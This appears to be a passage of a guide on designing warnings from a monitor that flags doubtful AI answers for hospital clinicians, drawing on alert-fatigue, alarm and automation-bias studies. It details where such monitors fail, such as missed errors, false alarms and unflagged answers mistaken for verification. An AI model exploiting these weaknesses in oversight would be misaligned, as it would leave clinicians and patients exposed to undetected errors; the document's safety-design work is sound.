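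In informal conversations, doctors at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital told researchers that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to override it. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts there in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most of the alerts deserved little attention. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug recorded as the allergen, and in 70% the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, which they would probably have treated differently if they had been weighing each alert.

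A high override rate can therefore reflect good judgement, habit or both. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report that harm seems uncommon after overrides of allergy alerts in general, but they found only one study that had measured it.

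A lack of complaints doesn't prove that alerts work. Some hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described little fatigue from alerts so poor that they had stopped relying on them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends replacing a single override rate with several measures, including how many alerts each role receives, how many need action, how fast people respond and what happens to patients afterwards.

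### Why clinicians stop responding

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts, and so many useless ones, that they lack the time or attention to pick out those that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond well to an alert when it is new but less well each month. Overload calls for fewer alerts, and desensitisation for retiring old ones or changing how they look.

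Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

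| Possible cause | What the researchers examined | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Each extra reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repetition | Each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats | 10% lower |
| Workload | Each 100 extra visits a year | No clear difference |
| Desensitisation | Six new reminders, each in use for at least six months | Fell after an early peak for one of the six |

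Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 lost its effect. Ancker and colleagues suspect that late in the season more of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The percentages are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. An extra reminder can therefore reduce the total number the clinician acts on. Accepting 20% of three reminders means acting on 0.60 per visit, while accepting 14% of four means acting on 0.56. The clinicians in the study already received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit.

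That calculation assumes that reminders caused the difference between clinicians, which the study can't establish. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had sicker patients or less time. The pattern was reversed in one result, where clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains this.

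Ancker and colleagues couldn't test low predictive value directly, because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. They used repeated alerts as a stand-in, reasoning that a repeat seldom tells the clinician anything new. About a third of all drug alerts were repeats, and these achieved little. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first alert, and 58.4% when they had accepted it.

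Clinicians may still become desensitised to other alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of messages asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may have responded less over time because the messages served a research project rather than the patient they were seeing.

### False alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or another vital sign looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm for 461 adults in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

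One patient accounted for 45% of those 12,671 alarms. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in six of the monitor's seven leads, but the seventh was strong enough for software to read. A hospital that sees many warnings should therefore look for a single faulty source before it changes the threshold for all patients.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, they filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward. The table shows the estimated time nurses took to respond to a potentially critical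 alarm when nobody was in the room.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pattern looks like alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. Bonafide's group then ran a larger study on one unit, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which were actionable. This time the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

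Other factors did affect response time. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action, and 10.7 if not. They reached alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average of under a minute for actionable alarms. That average is based on at most 50 alarms, but it suggests that the nurses were good at guessing which alarms were real.

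The larger study's results fit better with nurses using what they know about the child to estimate how likely an alarm is to matter than with every false alarm slowing the next response. The staffing result also qualifies what Ancker and colleagues found about workload. They counted visits per year, which doesn't show how busy a clinician was when an alert appeared.

How strongly alarm load is linked to fatigue is still unknown, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023). Newer devices have not solved the problem. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies,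 including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off.

### What has reduced the number of alerts

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that rarely help. After one children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues.

Removing alerts could also hide a real danger. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that checked for this and found that showing fewer alerts made prescribing safer in nine Dutch intensive-care units. The units switched at different times to a system that showed alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. The number of high-risk combinations that patients received then fell by 12% (plausible range 5% to 18%). *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing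 News, 2024) also reports that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination.

Some useless alerts result from malfunctions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt for hospital staff to check a new patient's home medicines. The prompt also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

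Alerts can also take the individual patient into account. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, cite a system for drugs that raise potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. The system used each patient's risk factors and cut the alerts by 92.8%. Naeem and colleagues proposed 14 refinements and four deletions at their own hospital in Jeddah, which they calculated would remove 32% of alerts, but they did not test the changes in use.

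Suppressing repeat alerts could remove even more. In Alabama, 52% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues infer that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. This too is untested, and a record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it.

Machine learning has produced the largest cuts in alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies of systems that learn from past prescriptions or past responses to alerts. In the studies that measured the change, the systems reduced alerts by 14% to 90%. Only two of the ten systems were in use in a hospital, and nobody had tested any of them on data from another hospital.

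One of the two was MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Older rule-based alerts | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | 371 | 4 |
| Alerts that were clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that changed practice | 5.3% | 43% |
| Relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | 59 | 3 |
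| Changes per 1,000 prescriptions | 20 | 2 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) credits MedAware with more than eight times as many prescribing changes as the older system, which is true per alert but not per prescription. The older system led to about ten times as many changes per prescription because it raised so many more alerts. MedAware ran alongside the older system and looked for different errors, so it added alerts rather than filtering the existing ones. A hospital that kept only MedAware would have lost most of the useful alerts along with the useless ones.

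The same figures offer some evidence that clinicians act on relevant alerts more often when a smaller share of all alerts is irrelevant. If only relevant alerts changed practice, clinicians acted on about a third of the relevant ones from the older system and about half of those from MedAware. The two systems raised different kinds of alert, so this can't show that the smaller share of irrelevant alerts caused the difference.

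The other working system cut alerts on children's outpatient prescriptions at a Korean university hospital from 1,613 to 158 a month. In tests it found 81% of prescription errors, and 73% of its detections were correct. A more recent system, MedGuard, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of those alerts, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025). Some acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than changing a drug.

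Graafsma and colleagues also describe filters that predict which alerts users will reject and hide them. On 3.5 million alerts from a US centre, the best filter could have hidden 54% while keeping at least 99% of the alerts that users followed. But these filters copy users' mistakes. In Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, a filter trained on their responses could hide nearly all of these alerts.

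A French study avoided that problem by using pharmacists' judgements of the prescriptions as its standard. Its system missed 26% of the orders that needed a pharmacist to intervene, and none of the missed errors was life-threatening. Any hospital that hides warnings should check the hidden ones in the same way.

### What carries over to flags on AI answers

Flags are better timed than order alerts. In the 2026 study of hospital staff's experiences, a clinician described dismissing an alert about resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened a chart for another purpose. A flag on an AI answer appears while the clinician is reading that answer and concerns the question they just asked, so they should have less reason to dismiss it as irrelevant.

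But a flag may also be easier to dismiss than an order alert. To override an order alert, a doctor often has to click a button and choose a reason before the order goes through. If a flag only marks an answer as doubtful, the doctor can read on without doing anything. To heed it, they have to do the search they hoped to avoid by asking the AI.

Dismissing a flag can also be riskier, because the doctor often doesn't know enough to judge the answer. Nurses in the larger alarm study could compensate for thousands of false alarms because they knew the children. Clinicians probably can't sort true flags from false ones in the same way, so the monitor's accuracy matters more.

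People who know less might also take flags more seriously. Nurse practitioners in the New York study accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology and so relied more on the software. Both groups accepted under 1% of the alerts, so the comparison is weak evidence that people who know less will respond better to flags.

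Error flags will repeat differently from order alerts, which recur when the same drug and patient trigger a fixed rule again. A monitor scores each answer separately, but if it mostly detects difficult subjects, it could flag an oncologist's questions all day. The hospital should count flags by department and type of question to find such clusters. In the San Francisco data, a similar count by patient identified the source of almost half the rhythm alarms.

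Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert may weaken clinicians' response to other types. If so, many poor AI flags could lead a doctor to miss an unrelated allergy alert. A hospital that adds flags should also look for old alerts to retire.

In the running example, 34% of flags are right at the stricter threshold, while only 1% of bedside alarms on the children's ward were actionable. Results from wards where almost every alarm is useless may therefore overstate the false-alarm problem for flags.

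### Set a flag budget

A flag budget is a set of limits that the hospital fixes before launch and uses to choose the threshold and the form of each flag. No study has tested such limits for AI answers, so the figures below are starting points. They apply to interrupting flags, which the user must deal with before reading or using the answer.

| Limit | Starting figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting flags per user | Two a day | Judgement, based on the time doctors already spend on alerts |
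| Repeats | None for the same user, patient and advice, unless the facts change | Evidence from drug alerts, where clinicians who overrode the first alert overrode 99.9% of repeats |
| Positive predictive value | At least one interrupting flag in three is right | Judgement, informed by the response to medication alerts of low and high relevance |

The daily limit is based on how much time doctors already spend on alerts. Naeem and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors received about 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them. If checking a flagged answer takes five minutes, two flags add ten minutes, or about a fifth more time. A hospital should replace the five minutes with its own timings, and it may decide that its doctors can spare more or less than ten minutes a day.

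Suppose 100 clinicians share the 10,000 monthly answers in the running example and each works 20 days a month, so they ask five questions a day on average. The average clinician would see a flag about every third day at the stricter threshold and slightly more than one a day at the looser one. Both rates are within the limit. But a clinician who asks 30 questions a day would see about two flags a day at the stricter threshold and seven at the looser one. The hospital should therefore check how many flags its heaviest users see, as well as the average.

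The limit is meant to guide the choice of threshold. The software must not enforce it by dropping flags, because the third flag of the day might be for a tenfold overdose. If users regularly get more than two flags a day, the hospital can raise the threshold, narrow the range of questions the service accepts, or turn the less serious flags into marks that don't interrupt.

The rule against repeat flags needs exceptions. A flag should appear again if the AI recommends a different dose, if the patient's kidney function or weight has changed, or if a different clinician asks. Rewording the question should not by itself bring the flag back. The rule should also apply only after the user has checked the first flag and recorded a decision, because users may close a flag without reading it. When a pharmacist has confirmed an answer, the service can store that result and not show the next user a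 flag on the same advice for the same patient.

The minimum of one true flag in three has the weakest basis. At Sheba, 16% of the older system's alerts were relevant and 5.3% changed practice, compared with 85% and 43% for MedAware. Those results don't show where between 16% and 85% the response improves. One in three is a compromise that allows two false alarms for each true one, and the stricter threshold in the running example only just meets it. At the looser threshold, 17% of flags would be true, which is close to the share of relevant alerts in the older system, whose alerts Sheba's doctors mostly ignored.

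For the average user in this example, predictive value is therefore a tighter limit than the number of flags, and it will be harder to meet as the model improves. Doctors who see only one flag a week could still learn that flags are usually wrong.

The one-in-three minimum should not apply to flags on possible serious errors, which are worth checking even when most are false. These flags should go to a pharmacist instead of interrupting the doctor, and the pharmacist's limit is set in review hours rather than flags per day.

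A hospital can check whether it will stay within these limits before launch by running the monitor in silent mode, which logs flags without showing them to users. The team at Sheba did this for several months, then turned on alerts in one internal-medicine department. In silent mode, the hospital can count flags per user and per department, find repeats and have clinicians judge a sample. It can't learn how users will respond, so it should review the limits after launch. If users check most flags carefully and the flags are often right, the hospital can show more. If the flags' accuracy hasn't changed but users check fewer of them each month, the hospital should show fewer and see whether the response recovers.

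## Design the warning for how clinicians respond

A hospital that keeps the number of flags within its limit still has to design them, because their wording and placement affect what clinicians do with flagged answers. The monitor may also change how carefully clinicians read unflagged answers, which are the great majority.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance, which means taking no precautions as long as it gives none. A doctor who looks up the meropenem dose because the answer is flagged is complying, while one who orders a drug without checking because the answer has no flag is relying on the system.

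In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is 34% in the running example. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged answers that are right, which is 97.3%. False alarms lower the positive predictive value and misses lower the negative predictive value, so false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance.

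*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student followed a drifting target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke an alert when it detected a failure, and the fourth had none. Failures occurred in half of the 80 trials.

| Type of aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | True alerts that students acted on | False alerts that students acted on | Missed failures that students found |
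|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 96% | None occurred | None occurred |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 93% | 35% | None occurred |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 100% | None occurred | 95% |

As expected, students whose aid missed failures acted on every alert but kept watching the gauge, and they found nearly all the failures themselves.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms also watched the gauge when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. Their joystick control during those silent periods was clearly worse than that of students with the accurate aid, and they were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

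Earlier work by the same group had suggested the same thing. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone missions. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the instruments behind the alarms and away from their other tasks.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar imbalance with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, which appeared in half of them. A red cue meant the digit was probably there, and a green cue meant it probably was not. In two groups, 90% of green cues were right. Students relied on those cues when 95% of red cues were right but ignored them when only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not change how students responded to red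 ones.

This result may not apply to clinicians. The students saw a target in half the images and learned after each image whether they had been right. A clinician in the running example gets 19 right answers for every wrong one and may never learn that an unflagged answer was wrong, so they could easily come to accept unflagged answers without particularly trusting the monitor. If the result did apply, clinicians who see flags that are right 34% of the time would not trust the absence of a flag and would keep checking unflagged answers, which would be safe but would save them no time.

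### What an absent flag means

In the running example, an unflagged answer has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, roughly half the 5% rate for answers in general. Clinicians may mistake the absence of a flag for verification and stop making the checks they used to make.

This can cancel the monitor's benefit. Let s be the share of wrong answers that clinicians would catch with no monitor, f the share of flagged wrong answers that they correct, and u the share of unflagged wrong answers that they still catch. The monitor increases the number of errors caught only if

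sensitivity × f + (1 − sensitivity) × u > s.

Suppose clinicians would catch 20% of the 500 wrong answers each month unaided, or 100. With the monitor, they correct half of the 250 errors it flags, or 125. But they check unflagged answers less, and catch only 5% of the 250 errors there, or about 13. The monitor still helps, because the total rises from 100 to about 138.

The result is different for serious errors if the monitor is worse at detecting them. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors are serious and the monitor flags only a quarter of those. Clinicians would have caught 40 serious errors unaided. With the monitor, they catch 25 of the 50 that are flagged and 7 or 8 of the 150 that aren't, or about 33. They catch more errors overall than before but fewer serious ones. These figures are illustrative, but a hospital that counts only the total caught could miss the same problem.

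There are indirect reasons to take the risk seriously. Clinicians who saw that a diagnostic AI had withheld a prediction missed more treatments, possibly because they took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in many kinds of decision support. Hunton and colleagues argue that a confidently worded answer can make a clinician feel that a question is settled when it isn't, which reduces the unease that would normally prompt a second look. A colleague might look doubtful or ask a follow-up question, but a chatbot rarely does. A flag can partly replace that reaction, but when no flag appears, clinicians may feel even more falsely reassured.

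A hospital can measure compliance and reliance by adapting the method of Wiczorek and colleagues, who compared each student's behaviour with and without cues. The hospital first runs the monitor without showing its flags and records how often clinicians open a reference or call a pharmacist after reading an answer, separately for answers that the monitor would and would not have flagged. It then shows the flags and counts again. If checks on flagged answers rise from 25% to 65%, compliance is 40 percentage points. If checks on unflagged answers fall from 18% to 6%, reliance is 12 points. The hospital needs separate baselines because clinicians may already check the more doubtful answers more often.

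### How often clinicians follow wrong answers

When the monitor misses an error, the clinician sees a wrong answer with no warning. Several experiments have recreated this situation by giving clinicians AI output that contained errors.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A clinician would also see a run of good answers followed by an unmarked bad one if the monitor on a mostly accurate service missed an error.

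Later trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

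Physicians with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the altered group. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so training and free choice did not prevent the harm.

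The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong answer may also have reached it independently. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, showed doctors a diagnostic assistant's suggestions in only some consultations, chosen at random. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant listened to all of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis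 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it.

The difference of 17 points is a better estimate of the display's influence than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to a large increase. The assistant helped overall, with the right diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

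These experiments concern diagnoses, and most questions in a clinical answering service will be of other kinds. Even so, they show that clinicians cannot be relied on to catch the wrong answers the monitor misses. They leave open how clinicians treat a wrong answer when they know a monitor is running. That knowledge could make them more or less careful.

### Whether explanations protect clinicians

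Showing clinicians the reasons for an AI prediction may not help them reject bad ones, although developers once hoped it would. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published by Jabbour's group in 2023, in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps on the X-rays showed that the AI was using irrelevant features such as bone density, but they did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

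A language model can explain itself in words, which may be easier to follow than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

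| What the radiologists saw | Model's first diagnosis was right | Gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

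(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right even though the diagnosis was wrong.)

Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot the model's errors. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning matched the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Their higher accuracy may partly reflect the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Their advantage over radiologists who saw the bare diagnosis remained after adjusting for this statistically, but it was not significant when the comparison was limited to cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

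The ranked list gives the clearer reason for caution. The researchers suggest that readers stop considering other options because a list of five named ones looks complete. The percentages come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses for each kind of output, and the model did not always fail on the same cases. Even so, a hospital should be wary of a warning that offers several alternative doses.

A persuasive explanation can also mislead. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases with help from language models. Better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but multiplied their odds of accepting wrong ones by 1.71. At that rate, a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would accept about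 53%. In one case, the model misidentified a different, benign-sounding tumour as a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers agreed with it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

Research since 2023 shows that the form of an explanation matters, but not that explanations reliably expose errors. A model that gives a wrong dose can usually give a plausible argument for it, so the reason in a warning should come from something other than the answering model, such as a dosing reference, a missing patient fact or a disagreement with another source.

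### Displays of uncertainty

Instead of an explanation, a system can show where it is uncertain and by how much. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that outlines infected areas on spinal MRI scans. The software ran each scan through its model many times with random parts of the network switched off, then coloured the areas where the results varied.

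Nine physicians assessed outlines for 30 patients, half with the coloured map and half without. The researchers had chosen ten cases with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones.

| Average result | Outline only | Outline with uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

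Higher average trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because a good display would raise trust in accurate outlines and lower it in poor ones. The average would rise by 0.6 points if trust rose by 1.2 on the 20 better cases and fell by 0.6 on the ten worst. It would also rise by 0.6 if trust rose equally on all 30, but physicians would then be more likely to accept the bad outlines. The published averages are consistent with either pattern.

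Physicians rated the outlines higher when they could see the map, even though the map did not change the outlines. This is concerning because they may have mistaken a more informative display for a more accurate result.

The shorter review time is equally ambiguous. Physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful areas and examined them well, or they may have skipped the unmarked areas. In four of five obvious failures, the map marked the area where the outline was wrong, but a physician who checked only the marked areas would have missed the error in the fifth. Showing better decisions would have required counting how often physicians corrected bad outlines and kept good ones, with and without the map.

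Duan and colleagues also propose sending scans with low uncertainty straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, and requiring review only for the rest. In their own test, about one in ten scans below the threshold had an unreliable outline. This policy would mistakenly treat the absence of a flag as approval, without requiring a physician to check the scan.

The findings about maps on scans don't transfer directly to written answers, which might show uncertainty with a highlighted sentence, a phrase such as "low confidence" or a percentage. The same measure of success applies to all three. A phrase is easy to read, but one doctor may take "low confidence" to mean a 10% chance of error and another a 60% chance. A percentage avoids that problem only if the hospital has converted the monitor's score into a probability. A hospital that has labelled a sample of its own flagged answers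 can instead write "About one in three answers with this flag is wrong". That statement is true of the running example and easy to check against the log.

### Interrupt or annotate

The alternative to an interrupting flag is an annotation, which appears beside the text and requires no response. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that placement alone can change a warning's influence. Students in a simulated production task kept responding to a useless warning signal throughout the experiment, and found it hardest to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging.

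This suggests that a mark on the dose itself will influence doctors more than a banner at the top of the page, whether the flag is right or wrong. The most prominent position should therefore go to flags that are usually right or that concern serious harm. A less reliable flag on a minor point can go in the margin. The evidence comes from students in a laboratory, so applying it to clinical answers is a matter of judgement.

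The best time to interrupt clinicians is just before they act, for example when they copy a dose into an order. If the warning comes earlier, they may have forgotten it by then. A hard stop, which blocks the order entirely, can delay treatment a patient needs, so a hospital should not adopt one based on a probe's score.

### Mark the doubtful claim or the whole answer

Marking the suspect sentence saves the reader from searching several paragraphs for the problem, but it requires a monitor that can locate errors, such as the probes Obeso and colleagues built. False marks add up over a long answer, so a hospital could use a higher threshold for marks within the text, or limit them to claims about doses, allergies and other matters where an error can cause serious harm.

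When a warning marks one claim, the reader may assume the unmarked sentences are sound. The warning should therefore state what the monitor checked. "This check covers the dose only" is short enough to fit beside the dose.

If the monitor scores only the answer as a whole, the warning should cover the whole answer and state that the error could be anywhere in it. A warning about an omission should also cover the whole answer, because there is no text to highlight. If the monitor has identified the missing item, a separate line can name it, for example "This answer gives no adjustment for dialysis".

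### State the reason and offer the source

Clinicians can act on a warning that gives a specific reason. With "The dose is below the range in the hospital reference", they can check the reference, but "low confidence" gives them nothing specific to check. The evidence for giving reasons is mostly indirect. COMPOSER's developers proposed something similar for indeterminate sepsis results, and the experiments on explanations mainly show which kind of reason to avoid.

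Offering a source has somewhat better support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more often as its output becomes harder to verify. If that relationship is causal, making answers easier to check should reduce blind acceptance. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany who commonly asked language models about drugs and doses. They most often checked answers against established references and guidelines. Several said they could spot an error only if they already knew enough about the subject.

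The link should open the relevant passage, not the front page of a 900-page formulary. It should also lead to a source the answering model did not write. Some of the trainees checked answers by questioning the model again, which won't reveal an error it repeats every time.

### Ask for the clinician's own view first

A clinician who has already estimated the dose can compare the AI's figure with their own. Nine of the 17 German trainees described using AI to check an assessment they had already made. One of them, who worked without a senior doctor at hand, wanted the AI to confirm an existing view, so clinicians who check this way can also end up looking for agreement.

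The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In Bondi's wildlife experiment, people did worse when they saw a wrong prediction before judging the photo, which favours forming a view first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Committing to a view first may therefore help protect clinicians from wrong answers but also make them less likely to accept correct ones.

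Asking for the doctor's view first therefore makes most sense for flagged answers about serious matters, where the AI's figure is unusually likely to be wrong. Doing this for every question would waste time. It also fails if the doctor has no view, as will often happen with a question about meropenem for a toddler on dialysis. The system can then ask for the facts that determine the dose, such as the weight and the type of dialysis, and open the reference before showing its own figure.

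Clinicians can't be expected to judge by introspection whether an AI's influence on them is good or bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), medical students ranked diagnoses before and after seeing AI output. The students who had been least accurate gained the most, but they did not seem able to tell whether the AI had helped or misled them.

### Avoid signs that imply verification

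A green tick, a shield or the words "No problems found" on an unflagged answer would encourage clinicians to rely on it, which the earlier calculation shows is dangerous. In the running example, 250 wrong answers a month would have the tick. The green light in a traffic-light display, such as the one Kenyan clinics used, poses the same risk unless users know exactly what it covers.

The default should be to leave unflagged answers unmarked and to state the monitor's limits where users ask their questions, in terms such as "The monitor misses about half of wrong answers". Training should repeat that figure. Putting "Not verified" on every unflagged answer is unlikely to solve the problem, because readers learn as little from a label that never changes as they did from Claude's constant caution in the dosing study. Answers that the monitor could not assess still need their own mark.

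If a pharmacist has confirmed an answer, the display can show this, with the pharmacist's name, the time and the part they checked. Clinicians should be able to tell this record of a person's check from a low risk score at a glance. These recommendations rest on judgement, supported by the experiments on compliance and reliance.

### Rewrite a warning on a dose

Suppose the service gives the doctor of the two-year-old on dialysis the answer from the dosing study, 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, with this warning:

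> Caution: this response may contain inaccuracies. Please verify before use.

The warning is so general that it would also fit a question about clinic opening hours. It doesn't show the doctor which part of the response is in doubt, how serious the error could be or where to check it.

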